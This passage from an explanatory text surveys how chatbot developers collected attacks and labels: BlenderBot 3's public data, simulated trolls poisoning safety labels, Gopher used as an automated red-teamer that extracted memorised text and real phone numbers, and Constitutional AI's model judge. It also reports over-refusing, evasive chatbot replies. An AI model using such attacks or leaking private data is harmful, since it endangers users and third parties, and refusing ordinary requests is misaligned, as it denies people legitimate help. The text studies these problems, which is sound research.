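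This produced far more data than any paid campaign. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, about 39 times as many as in BAD. They counted a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they call relatively arbitrary. 60,128 conversations (26%) met this threshold, although nobody had asked the users to attack.

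Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages. They considered 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the others. For the bot's replies, the figures were 2.4% and 0.6%. At the 2.4% rate, the bot wrote about 19,000 inappropriate replies in the adversarial conversations, more failures than any of the three laboratories had recorded in its paid campaign.

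Inappropriate replies were hard to find among the 800,000, and users' feedback helped little. Across all the conversations, users marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate, but crowdworkers considered 46% of those replies good. At most about 1,230 flags were therefore correct, covering roughly 4% of the inappropriate replies the bot probably wrote. Malice does not seem to be the main reason for the wrong flags, because crowdworkers disagreed with flags from ordinary conversations nearly as often as with flags from adversarial ones (44% and 50%).

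A public launch also gives the developer little control over who takes part. The users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile than those who came after it. After the press coverage, many conversations were about Facebook, Meta's chief executive and divisive political issues. The attacks therefore partly reflected Meta's public image, and another company's chatbot might attract different ones.

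The free labels were less useful than paid ones. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether people would consider a message good. One trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public reached 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. Training on both sets of labels, after filtering out unreliable users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages.

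The conversations themselves were more valuable. Retraining Meta's safety classifier with labelled messages from the deployment raised its F1 score on such messages from 51.4 to 98.4. These scores exaggerate the improvement, because the old classifier had screened the bot's replies, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. The new classifier was no better at detecting crowdworkers' attacks. It scored the same as the old one on BAD, and its score on the adversarial messages from "Build it Break it Fix it" fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

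Ordinary conversations also helped Meta limit evasiveness. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of the chatbot to give a fixed safe reply whenever a conversation became unsafe. In the most hostile conversations, 99.4% of its replies were then safe, compared with 64.2% for the original chatbot. But it used the fixed reply so often elsewhere that its score for general quality was only 39.7%, compared with 90.4% for a version without this training. The researchers then varied the wording of the safe reply and also trained the chatbot not to give such replies in safe conversations. Its quality score returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe.

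The results are probably too favourable, because Meta's own classifiers produced both scores and had also labelled much of the training data. Still, training on examples where caution is a mistake directly addresses over-refusal, and ordinary users supply many of them.

### People who label falsely

Some members of the public try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from feedback when some users, whom they call trolls, give false labels. They simulated the trolls in order to know which labels were false.

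The researchers took labelled messages from "Build it Break it Fix it" and divided them among imaginary users, about ten messages each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels in the main test. To keep the task difficult, they trained a safety classifier on only 200 messages. They then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

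To find false labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on all the others and compared its predictions for that part with the users' labels. They could then remove individual messages on which the classifier and the user disagreed, remove every message from users with many disagreements, or do both.

| What the researchers removed | Error with helpers only | Error when trolls reversed labels | Error when trolls labelled disguised insults "safe" |
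|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, using the known answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at users as well as messages helps because trolls repeat their behaviour. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. In ten messages, it will disagree with a helper about twice and with a troll who reverses 80% of labels about seven times. A single disagreement is weak evidence, but about 94% of such trolls would have at least five disagreements in ten messages, compared with 3% of helpers.

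The best filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples, so it also discarded a lot of good data. When there were no trolls, filtering raised the error from 4% to 5%, a small increase given the protection it provided.

All the filters failed against trolls who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them safe, and filtering produced a higher error than not filtering. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the classifier had little basis for identifying the trolls' labels as wrong.

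Filtering helped much less with real feedback. When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable users from BlenderBot 3's data, the accuracy of the classifier trained on public feedback rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. Real users were probably much more honest than the simulated ones, half of whom were trolls.

### A language model as the attacker

DeepMind automated the attacks in February 2022, seven months before it presented Sparrow. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions. A chatbot made by prompting Gopher answered them, and a classifier identified offensive answers.

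Nobody had to write an attack or read a reply, but the method still depended on crowdworkers. The researchers had trained the classifier on BAD, so its judgments reflected the standards of the people Meta had paid to label the conversations in that dataset.

For the simplest attacks, the researchers gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) led to replies that the classifier labeled offensive. At Anthropic's lowest rate of $1.50 per attack, 500,000 human attacks would have cost $750,000, although each of those attacks was a whole conversation rather than a single question.

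The researchers also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting offensive replies. With a weak penalty for drifting from its starting point, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" and were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as the 2,598 opening questions in BAD.

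The machine-written questions also exposed different failures. Of the BAD questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's simplest ones, so Gopher's were a better test of what might happen to a polite user. The researchers listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in BAD.

A program can also detect harms that a crowdworker could not easily spot, such as memorised text or real phone numbers. Perez and colleagues compared the replies with Gopher's training data and found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from it. They then changed the heading of the list to get questions about phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real helplines or people.

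The main weakness is the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, about 4,800 of the 18,444 failures, or a quarter, would be false alarms. Missed failures are worse, because nobody reads the replies that the classifier passes. Perez and colleagues advise using an unreliable classifier only to find candidates for people to check, and in DeepMind's announcement they describe the method as one component among many.

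Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object that finding more failures has limited value if a classifier can already recognise them, because the developer can use that classifier to filter the model's output. This is a good argument against just counting failures, but it is weaker when a failure reveals its cause. Perez and colleagues, for example, traced one offensive joke about dyslexic people to 546 copies in the training data, which engineers could remove.

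Casper and colleagues propose having people label the target model's own output before automating the attacks. They tested this by training two attackers to make GPT-3 produce false statements. The first attacker's reward came from a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, and the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier labelled false. For the second, people labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, and the resulting attacker got GPT-3 to make statements on political topics often associated with misinformation. The new labels gave the attacker a better target, but the two people who judged each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

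DeepMind combined human and machine attacks when it trained Sparrow. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow continued human conversations and answered adversarial questions that Glaese and colleagues had generated with the method from February. Sparrow also generated the user's messages in some conversations, which could run to 12 messages.

In one comparison, training only on raters' preferences made the model more popular but led it to break more rules. Adding either attacks or rewards from the rule model to the training reduced the violations, and using both worked best. But the researchers added the human and machine attacks together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the machine-written ones.

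### A language model as the rater

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human-written attacks but replaced human harmlessness comparisons with a language model's. The model uses a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary English, first to correct replies and then to compare them.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The engineers tell the assistant to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that using the neighbour's wifi without permission would invade their privacy and might be illegal. They then tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises the user not to get into the wifi.

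The assistant does this four times for each prompt, each time following a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The engineers then train another language model to imitate the revised replies, together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, this newly trained model writes two replies to each attack prompt. A separate judge model receives the conversation, both replies and one principle, such as choosing the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The engineers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two replies, for example 0.7 and 0.3, as the label. They then train a preference model on these labels and use it for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

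These labels retain information that Anthropic had discarded from its human comparisons, where a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Bai and colleagues found that using the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

They also had the judge reason in writing before it answered. This made its probabilities almost always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even when the judge was certain, its label could be no higher than 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41 in the formula for preference models.

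The method used no human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied much of the other data.

| Data | Who supplied it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers | 16 for revising replies and 16 for comparing them |
| Attack prompts for both stages | Crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Attack prompts for both stages | A language model | 140,335 |
| Extra attack prompts for reinforcement learning | A language model | 491,142 |
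| Harmlessness comparisons | A language model | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | Crowdworkers | 135,296 |

Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their replies. They judged the constitutional assistant significantly more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness comparisons. It was also less harmful than the earlier kinds of assistant at a given level of helpfulness. Letting the judge reason in writing made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The first stage alone produced a model that was more harmful and less helpful than the assistant trained on human comparisons.

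These results show that Anthropic could train a better assistant without human harmlessness labels, but not that a language model judges harm better than people do. To compare the two fairly, Anthropic would have had to give human raters and the language model the same principles and the same pairs of replies.

Bai and colleagues tested the judge directly on 438 pairs of replies that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. Large language models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the researchers had decided the right answers, so the test measured agreement with Anthropic's staff.

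### Less noise or a hidden judge

One argument for automated labels is that they remove the noise in human ratings, since a language model does not hurry to earn more and gives the same probabilities whenever it receives exactly the same question. The gain is limited because a preference model already averages out much of the random error in human labels. When one model supplies all 182,831 labels, any consistent bias it has affects the whole dataset, even though choosing principles at random varies the question.

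Bai and colleagues also argue that written principles are more transparent than human labels, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what a model will learn from them. This is an advantage because anyone can read a principle and object to it, and when Anthropic's assistant became preachy, the researchers could reword the principles without paying for new labels.

But the judge still has to interpret the principle. People disagree about what a wise and ethical person would say about abortion, for example, and the judge's answer depends on patterns in its training that nobody chose as a policy. A probability of 0.7 from a language model does not show which groups of people would object to a reply, and neither do Anthropic's anonymous human comparisons.

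Bai and colleagues found that the model's written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. In its fourth critique, the model wrote that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, though the user had not mentioned children. It then removed the legal warning from its reply. For large models, skipping the critiques had little effect on the harmlessness of the revised replies, so a critique may not explain why a reply changed.

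Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automation may obscure how decisions are made, and that developers could release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. They chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger group should help rewrite them. Constitutional AI makes the judge's instructions easier to examine than crowdsourcing did, but not the judge's values.

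### What people still supply

People still write the principles used in safety training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on general principles than on rigid rules, but it includes absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including for synthetic data and for ranking replies. A small change in the constitution's wording can therefore affect a very large number of automated labels.

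People still supply attacks, but many now do so as specialists or contestants, as in the 2025 contest against AI agents. Developers mainly use these attacks to test models, though they can also train on the successful ones. Open contests bring in people a developer would not have thought to hire. OpenAI used human-written attacks as a baseline for its automated attacker, GPT-Red.

Checking a sample of automated labels takes much less human work than labelling everything by hand. If people judged a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 182,831 automated comparisons, they could estimate how often they disagreed with the model to within about three percentage points. The sample would need to include difficult cases. When Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise harmful conversations, they used 254 that both the attacker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or the highest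 rating for harm. The test measured how well the models handled clear cases, but it left out the conversations on which people disagreed, where the choice of judge matters most.
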